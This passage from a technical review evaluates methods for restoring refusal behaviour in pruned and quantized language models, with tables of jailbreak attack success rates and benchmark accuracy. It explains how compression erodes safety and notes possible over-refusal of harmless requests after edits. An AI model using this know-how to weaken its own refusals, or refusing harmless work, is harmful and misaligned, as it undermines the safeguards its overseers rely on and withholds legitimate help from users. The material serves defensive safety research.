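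with *α* set to 0.02 for attention and 0.01 for the MLP. If the old matrix produced an output *y*, the new one produces *y* + *α*(*r* · *y*)*r*. The part of the output that lies along *r* grows by a factor of 1 + *α*‖*r*‖², and everything at right angles to *r* stays the same. With *α* = 0.02 and an *r* of length 1, a component of 5 becomes 5.1. If *r* has length 10, it becomes 15. The formula does not scale *r* to length one, so the strength of the edit depends heavily on how long the measured direction is.

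The edit takes less than ten seconds, plus about 15 minutes to find and test the direction. Chhabra and Khalili report its effect on attacks as relative changes, which the table converts into percentage attack success rates before and after the edit.

| Build at 50% sparsity | Plain requests | Suffix attack | Sampling attack, with markers | Sampling attack, without markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
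| Llama-2, Wanda on refusals | 17 → 10 | 13 → 11 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 26.0 → 22.4 |
| Llama-2, Wanda on general text | 17 → 14 | 24 → 14 | 2.2 → 2.0 | 31.6 → 27.7 |
| Llama-2, magnitude | 60 → 48 | 35 → 30 | 1.0 → 0.6 | 49.6 → 50.8 |
| Llama-3, Wanda on refusals | – | 4 → 4 | 7.0 → 5.4 | 7.6 → 7.6 |
| Llama-3, Wanda on general text | – | 13 → 11 | 11.2 → 10.0 | 12.0 → 9.9 |

The table omits Llama-3's results on plain requests because the reported changes are impossible. One of its builds fulfilled only 1 of 100 requests before the edit, so that number could not have fallen by the reported 18.4%.

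Most changes are improvements, but they are small. The clearest was against the suffix attack after calibration on general text, where ten fewer of 100 requests succeeded, although the rate was still above the original model's 9%. Magnitude-pruned Llama-2 still fulfilled nearly half of the plain requests.

The next table gives percent accuracy before and after the edit. The tests involve judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), answering school science questions (ARC), answering yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), filling in a blank (WinoGrande) and choosing the most plausible ending (HellaSwag).

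| Build | RTE | ARC | BoolQ | WinoGrande | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Wanda on refusals | 68.5 → 68.0 | 36.0 → 36.5 | 76.0 → 76.5 | 63.0 → 64.5 | 54.0 → 54.0 |
| Llama-2, Wanda on general text | 64.5 → 63.5 | 40.5 → 41.5 | 79.0 → 79.0 | 66.5 → 66.0 | 55.5 → 55.5 |
| Llama-2, magnitude | 54.0 → 52.0 | 34.0 → 34.5 | 69.0 → 68.5 | 63.0 → 61.5 | 48.0 → 48.0 |
| Llama-3, Wanda on refusals | 62.5 → 62.0 | 44.5 → 43.5 | 78.5 → 79.0 | 71.0 → 70.0 | 50.5 → 50.5 |
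| Llama-3, Wanda on general text | 62.5 → 62.5 | 45.0 → 46.0 | 82.0 → 82.0 | 67.5 → 68.5 | 51.5 → 51.5 |

No score fell by more than 2 points, but these tests only compare fixed answers, so a model has no opportunity to refuse. Chhabra and Khalili did not report how often the edited models refuse harmless requests. The edit could make such refusals more common, because the formula enlarges any component along *r*, including when a harmless prompt already has a small component towards refusal. In a separate test, adding the refusal direction to harmless prompts made the compressed models refuse them.

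It is also unclear why the edit works. Chhabra and Khalili attribute the loss of safety to a change in the refusal direction, but the edit did not reverse that change. The pruned models' refusal directions before and after the edit had a cosine similarity of 0.991 to 0.997.

The edit slightly reduces sparsity because it fills in the zeros of the two matrices. In Llama-2-7B, these matrices hold about 1% of the layers' weights, so overall sparsity falls from 50% to about 49.5%. A program could avoid this loss by keeping the pruned matrices unchanged and storing *r* and *r*ᵀ*W* separately, which takes only about 19,000 numbers.

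### Putting back pruned weights

*Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage method for restoring some of the weights that pruning deleted from vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

In the first stage, the method identifies the attention heads that matter most for safety. A head is one of several parallel units that carry out the attention step within a layer. The method nearly switches off one head at a time, measures how much the model's internal representation of harmful requests changes, and selects the few heads that cause the largest change.

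In the second stage, it scores the weights in those heads twice, once on harmful requests with refusals and once on harmless requests with useful answers. It restores a deleted weight only if the weight ranks high for safety and fairly high for usefulness. In one set-up, pruning kept the half of the weights that ranked highest for usefulness. The method then restored deleted weights that were 50% to 70% of the way down the usefulness ranking and in the top 35% for safety. A weight in the top 10% for safety but 90% of the way down the usefulness ranking stayed deleted.

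Li and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 11 billion weights, all pruned to 50% sparsity with Wanda. The attack success rates below are averages over two sets of harmful requests with images, labelled by a safety classifier. The general score averages scores on a multiple-choice test about images and a document-reading test.

| Model | Attack success, original / pruned / repaired (%) | Lost safety regained | General score, pruned → repaired | Restored weights per million deleted |
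|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8 / 22.2 / 16.8 | 35% | 76.1 → 77.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9 / 14.5 / 11.0 | 27% | 88.6 → 88.6 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.7 / 17.6 / 14.6 | 104% | 65.2 → 64.9 | 39 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.3 / 18.1 / 17.1 | 37% | 65.0 → 64.7 | 180 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.9 / 17.7 / 17.0 | 15% | 70.7 → 70.5 | 80 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 2.7 / 9.0 / 7.9 | 17% | 67.4 → 65.5 | 6.5 |

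The repair barely reduces sparsity. If pruning deletes 3 billion weights, the repair restores between about 5,000 and 540,000 of them. Some hardware runs a pruned model faster if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but a restored weight can break that pattern. A program would have to handle the restored weights separately to keep the speed. Li and colleagues tested the repair on two models pruned to this pattern, and it regained about a fifth of the lost safety.

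Five of the six models regain less than half of the safety they lost. The exception, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, regains all of it, but it had lost only 2.9 points.

The restored weights may not be specific to safety either. When Li and colleagues pruned Qwen2-VL to 60% sparsity, the repair lowered attack success only from 27.1% to 25.6% but raised the general score from 48.2 to 63.4. This suggests that the repair restores a few weights that matter for everything the model does, rather than weights dedicated to refusal. Restoring an equal number of randomly chosen weights in the same heads would help distinguish these explanations.

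Li and colleagues also infer that some weights harm safety, since they found that restoring whole heads worked less well than restoring selected weights. On the 500 requests in that comparison, the two methods differed by one reply for one model and two for the other.

They also tested the method on two text-only models, using 100 AdvBench requests. Pruning raised attack success from 0% to 6% for Qwen2.5-7B, and the repair lowered it to 4%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 4% to 23% with pruning and fell to 19% after the repair. Accuracy on BoolQ fell by 0.8 and 1.4 points. By comparison, Chhabra and Khalili's pruned models resisted suffix attacks about 10 points better when the calibration text contained refusals. Someone who prunes a model themselves can therefore probably gain more by changing the calibration text than by restoring weights afterwards.

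### Projecting adapters

Many people fine-tune a quantized model with an adapter, which leaves the quantized weights unchanged. If fine-tuning weakens refusal, the adapter is the natural place to repair it. *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) proposes projecting the adapter onto a safety-aligned subspace, a set of directions in which the weights can move without weakening refusal. If the adapter changes the weights by *D*, the repaired adapter changes them by *PD*, where *P* removes the part of the change outside the subspace. In two dimensions, if the adapter moves the weights by (3, 4) and only the first direction is safe, the projection leaves (3, 0).

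The subspace is hard to choose. If it is too narrow, the projection also removes what the user wanted the model to learn. Le's abstract proposes exploring the projection but gives no figures, so there is not yet evidence on how much refusal it restores or what the model loses.

*Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* reports that quantized models lose refusals more easily than 16-bit models during fine-tuning, because rounding shifts the model before training starts and then distorts the path training takes. Chen and colleagues' results with ten harmful examples fit this, although their builds also differed in how they were trained. The paper proposes a method, ExSQF, to restore safety.

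### The memory cost for a 3-billion-weight model

Keeping selected weights at 16 bits instead of 4 adds 12 bits for each of them. For 1% of 3 billion weights, this comes to

30 million × 12 bits = 360 million bits, or 45 MB.

Storing 5% of the weights at higher precision adds 225 MB. If the selected weights are scattered, the file must also record their positions. At 16 bits each, the positions add 60 MB for 1% of the weights and 300 MB for 5%, more than the extra precision itself. The table starts from a 4-bit build of 1.69 GB, including scales. For the last row, using one bit per weight in the model to mark the selected ones takes less space than listing their positions.

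| Share kept at 16 bits | Extra precision | Positions | Total file |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 1.69 GB |
| 1% | 45 MB | 60 MB | 1.79 GB |
| 5% | 225 MB | 300 MB | 2.21 GB |
| 60% | 2.70 GB | 375 MB | 4.76 GB |

An 8-bit build of the same model takes about 3.2 GB, less than the 60% version. A share of 1% or 5% would take an acceptable amount of memory, but it is unknown whether that would be enough to restore refusal. Chen and colleagues tested no share between zero and 20%, and at 20% their trained repair still left an attack success rate of 13.9%.

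### Repairs on phone-sized models

The published tests of repairs for compressed weights all used models too large to fit comfortably on a phone. Q-resafe was tested on models with 7 billion weights, AIRD on models with 7 and 8 billion, and HSR on models with 7 to 11 billion. At 4.5 bits per weight, 7 billion weights take 3.9 GB, and the conversation takes additional memory. Tan and colleagues, who restore refusal during quantization instead, also report results for models with 7 billion weights or more. Xu and colleagues used Per-Channel Reduction to help choose a repair for a smaller model, the 3.8-billion-weight Phi-3.5-mini, but that repair applies to the attention cache rather than the weights.
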